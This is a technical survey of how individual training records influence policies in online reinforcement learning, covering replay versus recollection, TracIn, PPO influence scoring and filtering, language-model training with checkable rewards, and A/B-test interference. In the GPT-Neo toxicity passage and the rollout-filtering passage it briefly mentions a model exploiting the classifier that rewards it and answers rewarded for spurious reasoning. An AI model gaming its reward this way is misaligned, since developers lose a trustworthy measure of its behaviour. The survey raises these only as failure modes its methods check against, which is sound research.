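Replay can also overstate an effect. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car with a table that stores a value for each action in each situation. They logged every update, so they could replay training exactly with some updates left out. In one situation, the car brakes and steers left instead of accelerating straight ahead because of a single record from episode 435, when accelerating straight ahead took it off the road. If they skip that record, the car prefers to accelerate. But a car trained without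 the record might well have accelerated there again, left the road and learned the same lesson. Irfan and colleagues say that their results describe edits to a fixed log and that retraining would also change exploration.

Rege's definition of recollection keeps everything up to and including the record as it happened, and averages over the chance events that follow. This average doesn't show what would have happened in one particular run with the same later luck. That is a counterfactual question, like the one about the clinic's patient, and answering it requires further assumptions about how chance determines each pull.

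### Splitting the effect in two

Let c stand for one possible sequence of later data. Q₁(c) is its probability if the learner uses the record and Q₀(c) its probability if the record has weight 0. F₁(c) and F₀(c) are the final results, such as the final value of θ, when the learner trains on c with and without the record. The record's contribution under recollection is the average result with the record minus the average result without it, which we can write as:

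contribution = expected replay + future-data correction

- Expected replay: the sum over all c of Q₁(c) · [F₁(c) − F₀(c)]
- Future-data correction: the sum over all c of [Q₁(c) − Q₀(c)] · F₀(c)

Rege states this for a very small change in w, where it is the product rule of calculus. Changing w changes both the result on each possible future and that future's probability. Expected replay includes only the change in results, and the correction adds the change in probabilities.

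We can calculate both parts for the two-armed bandit. As before, θ starts at 0.5, η is 0.5, and the learner pulls arm 1 first, which pays. Suppose arm 1 pays 60% of the time and arm 0 pays 30%, and training ends after the second pull.

| Second pull | Probability with the record | Probability without it | Final θ with the record | Final θ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, pays | 0.439 | 0.30 | 0.843 | 0.731 |
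| Arm 1, pays nothing | 0.292 | 0.20 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Arm 0, pays | 0.081 | 0.15 | 0.298 | 0.269 |
| Arm 0, pays nothing | 0.188 | 0.35 | 0.731 | 0.5 |

The average final θ is 0.745 with the record and 0.535 without it, so the record contributes 0.211 (calculated from unrounded averages). For expected replay, we keep the probabilities from the run with the record but use the final values without it, which gives an average of 0.583. Replay accounts for 0.163 of the contribution. The remaining 0.048 comes from the first payout making the learner more likely to pull arm 1 again.

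The correction is zero if the record does not change which data arrive, or if every possible future leads to the same result. It is largest when the record makes some futures much more likely and those futures end very differently from the rest. Rege compares it to a covariance between the shift in probability and the final result.

### Why replay cannot supply the correction

Knowing more about replay does not solve the problem. Rege imagines an analyst who knows the probability of every possible future in the original process and the replay result for each at every value of w. Rege then constructs worlds in which all this information is identical but the answers differ when the learner collects the later data again.

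Training in these worlds has two rounds. The first record is always the same, and after it the learner's parameter is θ = w − 1, which is 0 in an ordinary run. The second record is either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is:

1 / (1 + e^(−γθ))

The number γ determines how the learner affects the data, and it differs between worlds. The final parameter is a copy of the second record.

In an ordinary run θ is 0, so the second record is 1 half the time whatever γ is. If we replay the run with the second record frozen at 0 or 1, the final parameter equals the frozen value, whatever the weight on the first record. The analyst therefore cannot tell the worlds apart using either ordinary runs or replay.

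If the learner collects its data again without the first record (w = 0), θ becomes −1. The probability that the second record is 1 then falls to 12% if γ = 2 and rises to 88% if γ = −2. Removing the first record lowers the average final parameter by 0.38 when γ = 2 and raises it by 0.38 when γ = −2.

More ordinary runs would not help, because θ is always 0 when the second record arrives. The analyst needs an experiment that changes θ, as with the settled video service. A developer who knows how the data depend on θ can directly calculate the effect of collecting the data again, and Rege gives an exact procedure for this.

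### When logged data are enough

Logs can be enough if the learner's parameters affect later data only through its recorded actions. Rege calls this the action-only class. Situations and rewards may depend on earlier records, including earlier actions, but not on the parameters in any other way. Users can therefore react to recommendations they have seen. Borrowers who find out how a bank's model scores applications and adjust theirs to suit it would violate the condition.

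When it holds, removing a record changes the probability of a future only by changing the probabilities of the actions in it. The mechanisms that produce situations and rewards cancel. To get the average result under recollection, we replay each logged future without the record and multiply the result by a ratio for every later action:

ratio = probability of the action without the record / probability of the action with the record

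In the bandit, the probability of arm 1 at the second pull is 0.5 without the first record and 0.731 with it. Runs whose second pull is arm 1 therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.731 = 0.68, and runs whose second pull is arm 0 get 0.5/0.269 = 1.86. The weighted average of the final θ is 0.535, exactly the result of collecting the data again. We didn't need to know how often either arm pays, because the payout probabilities cancel in the weights and the logs already contain payouts in the right proportions. Bottou and colleagues relied on the same cancellation to estimate clicks under ad thresholds that Bing had not used.

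The analyst must know the update rule and the action probabilities, and must be able to evaluate the final result for the changed learner. Every future that the changed learner could produce must also have been possible for the original one. The loop example fails the last requirement. In week 1 the service recommends exactly 5.5 hours. Without the final it would have recommended exactly 5, and the log contains no week 1 with that recommendation. The ratios would work only if the service varied its recommendations at random.

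Even when logs can determine the correct value in principle, one log gives only a rough estimate. The calculation averages over many runs that share the same history up to the record, but a deployed system has only one such run. In the bandit, a single run would give an estimate between 0.34 and 0.93, depending on the second pull, whereas the correct value is 0.535. Longer runs make the estimate less reliable because the ratios multiply.

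If the environment uses the learner's parameters in some unknown way, γ cannot be identified at all, even from a complete description of the original process. Rege proves this with the two-round worlds described above, treating the second record as either a reward or a situation.

### When the two methods disagree about the sign

Replay and recollection can give opposite answers on whether a record raised or lowered the final result. Rege proves this for a two-round bandit. θ starts at 0.25, and the first pull is arm 1, which gives a reward. The first-round learning rate is about 0.27, chosen so that this reward raises θ to exactly 0.5. Arm 1 always gives a reward, arm 0 almost always does, and the second-round learning rate is above 1.

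Suppose arm 0 pays 99% of the time and the second learning rate is 1.5. Removing the first record raises the average final θ by 0.017 under replay but lowers it by 0.22 under recollection. Replay therefore implies that a payout from arm 1 made the learner slightly less inclined to pull arm 1.

This happens because the update divides by the probability of the pull. Without the first record, θ is still 0.25 at the second round, and a payout from arm 1 raises it to 0.993. With the record, θ is already 0.5, so the step is smaller and the same payout raises it only to 0.953. Replaying a frozen log therefore makes the first record appear to lower θ, but it leaves out that without the record the learner would pull arm 1 a quarter of the time instead of half the time.

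Rege's verbal explanation of the theorem uses a different example. A learner pulls the worse arm, gets no reward, and shifts toward the better arm as a result, an effect that replay does not capture. This example does not fit the paper's update rule. The rule multiplies the whole change by the reward, so a reward of zero leaves θ unchanged, and changing the record's weight has no effect under either method. The example would fit an algorithm that uses advantages, where a below-average reward does change the policy. The mismatch does not affect the theorem, because its proof uses a pull that earned a reward.

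The sign can flip even with a small learning rate. Suppose a good arm always gives a reward and a poor arm gives one 1% of the time. In the second round, the learner pulls the good arm with probability 0.001, and the learning rate η is 0.008. If it does pull the good arm, the reward raises that arm's log-odds by 0.008/0.001 = 8 and its probability to about 0.75.

Suppose changing the weight on the first record raises the good arm's log-odds slightly at the second round. The table gives the resulting change in the good arm's average final probability, per unit of log-odds.

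| Source of the change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Runs that pull the good arm: the payout causes a smaller step | −0.0013 |
| Runs that pull the poor arm: the probability stays slightly higher | +0.0010 |
| Total under replay | −0.0003 |
| The learner pulls the good arm more often | +0.0007 |
| Total under recollection | +0.0004 |

Replaying the frozen log accounts for the smaller step but not for the more frequent pulls of the good arm. If the first record was a rare payout from the poor arm, it lowered the good arm's log-odds. Replay would then rate the record as helpful for finding the good arm, while recollection would correctly rate it as harmful. The record's effect is only a few millionths, but a developer who used replay to choose which records to delete would keep this harmful one.

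Both examples depend on an update that takes very large steps after rare actions. PPO also divides by the action's probability under the old policy, but it multiplies by the probability under the new policy, which offsets most of the increase in step size. This mechanism is therefore much weaker in PPO, though the theorem does not rule out others.

### When replay is close enough

Replay becomes more accurate as the learning rate falls. For the bandit, Rege assumes that θ always stays between c and 1 − c and that η is at most c/(1 − c). If η is constant and n rounds remain, the gap between the influence under recollection and expected replay is at most:

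K · n² · η² / (16c³)

Here K is the steepest slope of the final result as a function of θ. With n fixed, halving η cuts this limit to a quarter but typically only halves a record's own effect, so the gap becomes small relative to the effect as η shrinks. The theorem does not cover the case with the rare good arm, because c would be 0.001 and η is eight times too large.

The factor n² matters because a learner that takes small steps usually takes many of them. Suppose the service in the loop example uses η = 0.01. Three weeks after the first update, the final's effect on θ is 0.0097 under replay and 0.0099 under recollection. After 300 weeks, it is about 0.0005 under replay and 0.0055 under recollection. A small learning rate therefore makes replay accurate over a few rounds, but not necessarily over all of training.

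The available experiments cover short periods. Liu and colleagues estimated the influence of records on simulated robots, both including and excluding the sampling effect, and the two sets of estimates predicted the results of retraining almost equally well. But the test used two consecutive training rounds, which gave the changed policy only one chance to collect different data. Liu and colleagues did not establish when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

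### Recollecting only the next few rounds

Rege covers the range between replay and full recollection by letting the changed learner influence its data for the next L rounds. After that, each new record has the distribution it would have had if the learner had used the original record and then seen the same later data. The changed learner keeps updating on the incoming data until training ends. Setting L = 0 gives expected replay, and setting L to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection.

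For the cup final's effect on θ in week 4, there are three later records, from weeks 1, 2 and 3.

| L | Effect on θ in week 4 | Added by the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | |
| 1 | 0.2245 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.3145 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.3645 | 0.05 |

Letting the learner collect one week of data again recovers more than half of the correction, and each further week adds 5/9 as much as the week before. A short window is therefore a reasonable approximation in this loop.

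Rege proves that the error is exactly the sum of the contributions from the omitted rounds. The size of each contribution depends on how much of the record's effect remains in the parameters, how strongly the new data depend on those parameters, and how much the final result varies with the next record. If we can bound all three, we can choose the smallest L that keeps the error below a given tolerance.

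These limits may be hard to find for a real system because we often don't know how the data depends on the parameters. In a large neural network, an update can also amplify a small change in the parameters, and a worst-case limit that grows at every step soon becomes too large to be useful.

Hu and colleagues use a still narrower window, studying how the records from one round affect that round's update while the batch of data is fixed. They stop at one round because sampling new data is random and has no derivative that their method could use, and they warn that errors from ignoring this sampling may grow exponentially over several rounds. Rege treats methods like this as approximations to recollection with a small L and a result measured soon after the record. They are therefore useful for studying one update, but do not support a claim about the record's effect on the finished policy.

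### Sorting attribution claims

Rege classifies attribution claims by the unit whose influence we measure, how we treat later data, and the target, which is the result the unit is supposed to have influenced. Two claims about the same training run can differ in any of these choices without contradicting each other.

The unit of attribution can be smaller or larger than a record. Irfan and colleagues compare skipping the record from episode 435 with keeping it but removing its penalty for leaving the road. Skipping the record changes the car's choice, but removing only the penalty does not. Even without the penalty, the record still marks the end of the episode, so the car gains no further reward by accelerating off the road. We can therefore attribute the choice to the record but not to its penalty alone.

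Irfan and colleagues also tested much larger units. After the last stage of training, the car reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When they replayed that stage's final 1,200 episodes without the updates that involved a driving error or hazard, it reached the goal from none. Removing only the penalties had the same result. The edited records made up 22% of the updates in those episodes, and they did not remove an equal number of ordinary ones for comparison, so some of the collapse may be due to the number of edits. They also trained the car only once.

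A group of rollouts can also be the unit of attribution. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word. A few supervised examples introduced the link, and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some answers that contained the second word. In three runs, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus lowered the share of test prompts on which the model produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Leaving out an equal number of random answers changed nothing. In the first run, the retrained model still produced the word on about 65% of test prompts, so the bonus explained only part of the behavior. These figures measure the effect of removing the whole group, not the contribution of any single answer.

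Whether a method holds later data fixed is a separate question from how far ahead it measures influence. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* measures influence on a target defined with later rollouts from a better policy, but it holds the training rollouts fixed. Its method therefore covers a longer period than Hu and colleagues' does, but it is still a form of replay. Liu and colleagues instead define influence in terms of what happens when the learner collects later rollouts again.

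The choice of target can determine the answer before we calculate anything. For the effect of the cup final on viewing in week 2, recollection gives 0.36 hours, while replay gives zero because it holds that week's viewing at its recorded value. Replay can attribute changes in the learner during the frozen period, but not changes in the data.

| Work | Unit | Later data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
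| Hu and colleagues | One record in one round | None beyond that round | The probability of an action, or an estimate of reward |
| Irfan and colleagues | Logged updates, or only their penalties | Frozen | The car's choice of action, or whether it reaches the goal |
| *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* | One training example | Frozen | A measure based on a later, better policy |
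| Liu and colleagues | One occurrence in one update | Collected again | An estimate of the final policy's reward |
| Nautiyal | All answers that earned the bonus | Retraining, which normally collects new answers | The share of test prompts that produce the word |

A method can also define influence one way and calculate it another. Liu and colleagues define influence by recollection, but the version they use to filter training data leaves out the sampling effect to save computation. Its scores therefore estimate influence under replay, and how closely they approximate influence under recollection depends on the size of the omitted effect.

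## Measuring the influence of a training record in online reinforcement learning

The most direct way to measure a record's influence is to retrain without it. A typical batch in Hu and colleagues' experiments contains 2,048 records, so testing each record in one batch would take 2,048 training runs, and many more to average out chance. Researchers therefore estimate influence from gradients. The gradient of a quantity lists its slope with respect to each parameter, which shows how the quantity would respond to a small change in them.

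### Influence functions and TracIn

Influence functions estimate how a model's trained parameters would change if one record counted slightly more or less. They date from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-Box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The calculation assumes that the dataset is fixed and that training has minimized the loss. An online learner meets neither condition because it moves on to a new batch after a few updates.

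TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the actual training run instead. For every update that used the record, it adds:

η · (gradient of the target) · (gradient of the record's loss)

The target is whatever we want to explain, such as the probability of an action. We multiply the two gradients by multiplying their entries for each parameter and adding up the results. The product is large if learning from the record moves the parameters in a direction that changes the target a lot.

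In the loop example, with loss ½(z − θ)² and θ as the target, the cup final gets a TracIn score of 0.5 (ignoring the sign), which equals its effect on θ in week 1. The score stays at 0.5 as training continues, but the real effect in week 4 is 0.3645 under recollection and 0.0625 under replay. The two differ because TracIn measures a record's initial effect and doesn't account for how later updates weaken or amplify it.

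### Scoring the records of one round

Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn to PPO, scoring each record only by its effect on the updates made in its own round. A record contains the situation, the action, the reward, the action's log-probability, the advantage and an estimate of the situation's value.

They use two targets. To explain a behavior, they use the log-probability of a particular action in a particular situation. To explain success, they would ideally use the policy's expected total reward, but this is hard to work with. It depends on data that the policy itself generates, so there is no fixed test set, and total rewards vary a lot from one run to the next. They use a substitute:

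return target = average of log π(a | s) · advantage

The average covers records from a reference policy, the policy at the start of the round, so the batch that trains the policy can also serve as the test set, and no separate one is needed. Raising this target makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in a single situation, each with probability 0.5, and its parameter is the log-odds of action 1. The batch has four records, and the last one has the wrong advantage. A record's score is its update to the parameter multiplied by the batch's average update, which is 0.25. Both updates leave out the learning rate.

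| Action | Advantage | Push on the log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| 0 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

The faulty record gets a negative score because it pushes against the average of the batch. If three of the four advantages were wrong, the one correct record would get the negative score instead. The method therefore depends on the batch being right overall. Hu and colleagues found that in rounds where ordinary PPO fails to improve the policy, the scores can become unreliable, and removing the records with negative scores may not help.

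Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation. A score shows which way a record pushed the policy, but not what the policy would have been without that record.

### Harmful records and wrong advantages

Hu and colleagues found that the advantages with the wrong sign in FrozenLake's most harmful records were often also far from the true values. They estimated the true values by averaging the results of many runs from the same situation and action. In MiniGrid, another navigation game, the most harmful records included moves away from the goal that had positive advantages.

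Directly removing the records with wrong advantages worked as well as using influence scores in FrozenLake. In MiniGrid, which has many more situations, it made training worse than ordinary PPO. Hu and colleagues suggest, as possible explanations, that the estimates of the true advantages were noisy because the learner rarely visited the same situation twice, and that influence scores may also detect harm unrelated to the advantage.

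### How a behavior forms

Different records matter most for a behavior at different points in training. Hu and colleagues followed a simulated car as it learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle, and found three phases.

In the first phase, the most influential records were of slowing down with a positive advantage, or of doing something else with a negative one, whether or not there was a car in front. In the second phase, the top records came mainly from situations similar to the target, in which the car was following another vehicle. In the third, the policy had almost stopped changing, most scores were close to zero, and the ranking was mostly noise.

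They measured the transition with a quantity called roughness:

roughness = sum of w · (difference in influence)² / sum of w

The sums cover pairs of records, and w is larger for pairs from more similar situations. Roughness is low if similar situations have similar influence. It stayed high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and then remained low. The same pattern appeared in Acrobot, where the learner swings up a two-part arm. Two tasks don't establish a general law, but they show why attribution needs to specify the occurrence of a record. A record of slowing down on an open road could help form that habit early in training and contribute almost nothing to it later.

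### Filtering one round at a time

Hu and colleagues tested the scores by removing the records with negative scores from a single round and retraining from the start of that round. This usually improved the policy, while removing a similar number of records at random usually made it worse.

They then filtered every round of training. Across six simulated tasks, with three runs each, the filtered learner needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. The computing time to reach PPO's best result fell by 29% to 72%. To keep the overhead small, they calculated the scores only once per round, using the parameters from the start of that round.

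Removing every record with a negative score usually worked less well than removing only the most negative ones. Influence does not add up across records, because removing one can change the value of another. The best share to remove ranged from half of the negative records in simple tasks to about 6% in BipedalWalker, a walking robot task. Hu and colleagues report results for the best share in each task, so a developer would have to tune the share for a new task to expect similar gains.

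They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Each training record was a prompt with its complete answer. Filtering removed about half of the answers, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, and the model also needed fewer rounds. In total, training took about a quarter of the usual computing time. Much of this gain came from training on less data per round.

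### Following a record into later rounds

A record's score for one round can misrepresent its longer-term effect. Liu and colleagues give examples from LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, in which records that stabilized the lander appeared harmful over one round but helped over several. They also found that one-round scores tend to be too high for records from late in an episode.

Their method, RL-IF, estimates a record's influence under recollection by tracking the difference d that removing it makes to the parameters. The first difference is the record's missing push. Each later update then changes it:

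new d = A · d + B · d₀

The matrix A determines the optimization effect, which is how much of the existing difference remains after an update on the same data. A equals I − η · H, where H contains the second derivatives of the average loss. The sampling effect is B · d₀, where d₀ is the difference at the start of the round, when the policy collected the batch. B is zero in the record's own round because the policy collected that batch before training on the record.

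Hu and colleagues had stopped at this point because sampling has no derivative. Liu and colleagues instead differentiate the probability of each record. If a changed policy would produce a record more often, that record's effect on the parameters gets more weight. They multiply the last d by the gradient of the target to get the final score. A single pass backward through the training run produces the scores for all records.

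The loop example has one parameter and one update per week, so d and d₀ are the same. The second derivative of its loss is 1, so A = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An extra recommended hour adds 0.8 hours of viewing, and half of that enters the update, so B = 0.4. The cup final's initial push of 0.5 is therefore multiplied by A + B = 0.9 each week and reaches 0.3645 in week 4, the same value as under recollection. Without B, the push halves each week and reaches 0.0625, the same value as under replay.

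The method is exact in this example because all the equations are linear, but for a neural network it is an approximation that holds for small changes. Like TracIn, it assumes plain gradient descent, although many of the experiments use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

### A limit on the sampling effect

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from leaving out B. Suppose that in each round the sampling effect adds at most a share ρ of the optimization effect. After H rounds, the relative gap is then at most:

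(1 + ρ)^H − 1

In the loop example, ρ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the gap after three rounds is 1.8³ − 1 = 4.8, and recollection gives almost six times the effect of replay. If ρ stays constant, the limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The limit on the gap grows much more slowly if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/h, where h is the number of rounds since the record. After H rounds, the limit is then e^α · H^α − 1 times the optimization effect, where α depends on the initial learning rate, the size of the gradients and how strongly the data respond to the policy. With α = 0.01, the gap is at most 2.6% of the optimization effect after five rounds and 7.5% after 500. With α = 1, the limit after five rounds is 12.6 times the optimization effect, which is too loose to be useful. The limit therefore guarantees a small gap only if α is small.

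Even a small gap can reverse the sign of a record's influence. The theorem bounds the gap as a percentage of the largest optimization effect that a change of the same size could have. If that maximum is 1, a limit of 2.6% allows a gap of 0.026. A record with an optimization effect of +0.01 on the target could then have a total effect anywhere between −0.016 and +0.036.

### Comparing the scores with retraining

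Removing one record usually changes the final policy too little to distinguish from chance, so Liu and colleagues mainly tested groups of records. They used two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and two consecutive rounds of training. For each of 100 random groups of 4,096 records, they removed the group, retrained 32 times with newly collected later data, and averaged the change in the validation loss. They added up the influence scores in each group and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the measured changes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the sums put the groups in the same order as the measured changes.

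| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Tracking later updates clearly improved the predictions, while including the sampling effect made almost no difference. On Ant, TracIn's score had a standard error of 0.102 and was not distinguishable from zero.

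All these correlations are low. A linear fit to the RL-IF scores would explain only about 3% of the variation in measured effects on Ant and 7% on HalfCheetah. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since even an average of 32 retraining runs depends partly on chance. Some may arise because a group's effect differs from the sum of its records' effects. The scores may also be inaccurate. We could estimate the noise by repeating the 32 retraining runs for each group and checking how well the two sets of measurements agree.

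Weak scores can still be useful for filtering, because a slight tendency to pick out harmful records adds up over thousands of records. They are much weaker evidence that a particular record caused a particular behavior.

### The dispute over the size of the sampling effect

These results are compatible with Rege's proof that replay and recollection can give a record different signs, because the proof shows only that such cases exist. Rege also proves that in a simple bandit the gap becomes small when the learning rate is low, and the Ant and HalfCheetah experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001. The test by Liu and colleagues also summed scores over thousands of records, which could hide sign reversals in individual records.

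The test also included only one new round of data collection. In the loop example, leaving out the sampling effect gives 0.25 instead of 0.45 after one such round, which is just over half the correct value. After three rounds, it gives less than a fifth of the correct value.

Another problem is that Liu and colleagues calculate the sampling effect using only the probability of the action once the learner is in the record's situation. In principle, B depends on how the policy changes the probability of the entire record, including the chance of reaching that situation.

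Suppose a robot turns left at a junction half the time, and removing a training record lowers this to 40%. Records from the left corridor then become a fifth less common. The approximation counts the changed choice at the junction but not the drop in corridor records, because the robot's choices inside the corridor have not changed. In a long task, many earlier actions determine which situations the learner reaches, so the approximation could omit much of the sampling effect. The nearly identical scores therefore show that this estimate of the effect adds little on these two robots, but the effect itself could still be large.

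Liu and colleagues also found a case, in FrozenLake, where the sampling effect seems to matter. They tested the removal of single records over two rounds, using 256 retraining runs. Estimates that included the sampling effect had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.46 for estimates that left it out. TracIn scored 0.54, so tracking only the optimization effect did no better than ignoring later updates. Week 4 of the loop example shows how this can happen, since TracIn's 0.5 is closer to the correct 0.3645 than replay's 0.0625 is. However, the standard errors of the two lower FrozenLake scores were about 0.16, so the exact order could be due to chance.

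To explain the difference between tasks, Liu and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by a measure of how strongly the data depend on the policy, then divided by the curvature of the loss. This ratio was about 500 times as large in FrozenLake as in HalfCheetah, and 18,000 times as large as in Ant. The ratio may help developers judge when they can leave out the sampling effect, but three tasks are too few to set a threshold.

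For a more direct test, researchers could retrain twice, leaving out the same records each time, once with later data frozen and once with new data, and compare the results over many rounds. This would not require an estimate of the sampling effect.

### Filtering over several rounds

Liu and colleagues used their scores in a filtering method, RINSE. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records from those rounds, and discards a share of the most harmful ones. It then returns to the starting policy and trains again on the remaining records. The method leaves out the sampling effect and doesn't collect new data for the second pass, so its success is evidence that the scores help select data, but not that they correctly predict what would happen if the data were collected again.

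On six simulated tasks, RINSE needed 45% to 75% as much data as ordinary PPO to reach similar performance. The one-round method by Hu and colleagues needed 53% to 86%. RINSE's time savings were smaller than its data savings because it trains twice and calculates scores. It was faster than PPO on four tasks but took 3% longer on Ant and 16% longer on FrozenLake. On Ant, its best average reward was 1,643, compared with 862 for the one-round method and 734 for PPO, although results varied widely between runs.

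The benefit of looking further ahead leveled off at around five rounds, and the longest periods sometimes made the selection slightly worse. After many rounds, the old data no longer match what the retrained policy would collect.

Liu and colleagues repeated the toxicity task with GPT-Neo. Each round collected 64 answers, and both filtering methods discarded up to 10% of the data. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as one-round filtering. A separate classifier measured toxicity on prompts from a different dataset, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to exploit the classifier that rewarded it. At the same level of toxicity, the RINSE-trained model's text was at least as fluent and varied as the ordinary model's.

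### Reusing stored experience

PPO discards each batch after one round, but many other algorithms keep old records in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) estimate how records in such a buffer influence the agent's performance. Rege classifies this as a form of replay if the contents of the buffer stay fixed. To cover recollection, the learner's state would have to include the buffer as well as the policy's parameters, because removing a record changes which records enter the buffer later and which ones the learner draws from it.

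### Language models with checkable rewards

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 measure influence in language models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They differ in what they score and what they hold fixed.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) defines influence as how much a single update on one problem changes the model's log-probability of a given answer to another. This measure does not account for later updates or later data. The method in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores each generated answer in a PPO batch and filters out the harmful ones. It aims to catch correct answers that rest on spurious reasoning, which a reward for the final answer would reinforce. Rege groups this method with the local approach of Hu and colleagues. Tan and colleagues (2025) instead measure how removing a training example changes the final training reward.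 According to Rege, they estimate this by retracing the path of training, and they score the example itself rather than one occurrence of it.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a prompt a high score if training on it would push the parameters in the same direction as training on a small set of validation problems. Calculating this score for the current model would normally require generating new answers to every prompt. In one setup, generating a batch of answers took 320 seconds, while a training step took 36. The method therefore generates answers once, with the starting model, and reuses them throughout training.

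To adjust for changes in the model, Zhu and colleagues weight each token by its current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. This corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the different text that the current model would have written before it. Liu and colleagues make the same approximation when they count changed actions but not changed situations. Zhu and colleagues note that the model usually stays close to its starting point, but they do not analyze the bias that the approximation introduces.

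The method scores all the prompts again at regular intervals and trains on the top 10%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the same accuracy as with the full dataset in 2.66 times fewer steps, and about 2.2 times faster including scoring time. After 1,000 steps, accuracy on the benchmarks that supplied the validation problems was 70.3%, compared with 69.4% for the full dataset and 68.0% for a random 10%. The speedup is much larger than the gain in accuracy because accuracy was rising slowly by then, so a small lead saved many steps.

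They also checked how well the old answers could replace new ones. After 200 training steps, they calculated the gradients for 50 problems, once with the old answers and once with new ones. For 40 of the problems, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was above 0.6, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the test included only problems that both the starting model and the current one sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

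The method works less well on problems that the starting model always failed. The starting model's stored answers to such a problem all have the same reward, so their advantages and the estimated gradient are zero. The current model may have learned to solve the problem half the time, which would make the problem useful for training, but the problem's score would still be based on the old failures.

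## Finding causes when users are part of the loop

Developers know their learner's update rule, but nobody has equations for how its users respond, so companies study those responses with A/B tests. These tests randomly assign people to the current version of a product (the control group) or a changed one (the treatment group) and compare the results. The comparison assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users get. A service that keeps learning from all its users violates this assumption, because data from the treatment group also change what the control group sees.

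### How shared training data hide an effect

Suppose the video service in the loop example tests a new player that makes people watch one more hour of football a week. If everyone got it, c would rise from 1 to 2. With b = 0.8, viewing would eventually rise from 5 to 10 hours, because the loop multiplies a lasting change by 5. Instead, the service gives the player to half its users and keeps training a single θ on everyone's viewing.

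Control users watch 1 + 0.8 · θ hours and treatment users watch 2 + 0.8 · θ. The average is 1.5 + 0.8 · θ, so θ settles at 7.5. The test shows a difference of 1 hour, although a full release would add 5 hours.

| Recommendations during the test | Treatment viewing | Control viewing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One θ, trained on both groups | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| One θ, frozen at 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| A separate θ for each group | 10 | 5 | 5 |

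A larger or longer test on pooled data would still show 1 hour, because both groups get the same θ and its effect cancels out. The test correctly measures the player's effect when recommendations are equal, but the company wants to know what a release would do. The missing effect is partly visible in the control group, whose viewing rose from 5 to 7 hours, but that rise is lost when the groups are compared only with each other.

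Giving each group its own θ leads to the right answer, but slowly. With η = 0.5, the difference is 1 hour in the first week, 2.4 hours four weeks later and 4.5 hours after 20 weeks. Coding assistants such as Cursor's Composer, which trains on users' responses in five-hour cycles, would have the same problem if two versions being tested learned from the same pool of responses.

### Training each version on its own data

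*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) compares several remedies in a simulation. A simulated platform ranks videos by their predicted viewing time plus α times the predicted chance that the user will finish them. A lower α favors long videos, which people watch for longer but finish less often. The prediction models use the same coefficients for long and short videos, although the true coefficients differ, so the predictions depend on the mix of videos in the training data.

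The test compared α = 10 with α = 9 on 1.28 million users, and Si repeated it 100 times. The table gives the results for one outcome, the share of videos shown that were short. The last column comes from tests of two identical versions, in which a method should report a significant difference 5% of the time.

| Method | Bias, half of users treated | Spread between runs | Bias, a fifth treated | False positives |
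|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 4% |
| Frozen models | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.003 | 0.015 | −0.019 | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 45% |

An analyst with only one test would calculate a standard error of about 0.001 for every method. With pooled data, the bias is 18 times that standard error, so the analyst would be very confident in a wrong number. With separate data, the bias is small if the groups are equal, but results vary between runs 15 times as much as the standard error implies.

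The likely reason is that everyone in a group gets recommendations from the same model. If that model happens to learn slightly wrong predictions, the error affects all 640,000 users in the same direction. The usual formula treats the users as independent observations, but there are only two trained models to compare. That would also explain why two identical versions looked different in 94% of tests.

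Keeping the data separate has other drawbacks. Each model trains on smaller batches, which can change how it learns, so the result may not predict what happens after a full release. Users also get slightly worse recommendations during the test. When a fifth of users were in the treatment group, their average score on the platform's ranking formula was about 0.5% lower than it would have been under a full release. Si notes that such losses add up on platforms that run thousands of experiments a day.

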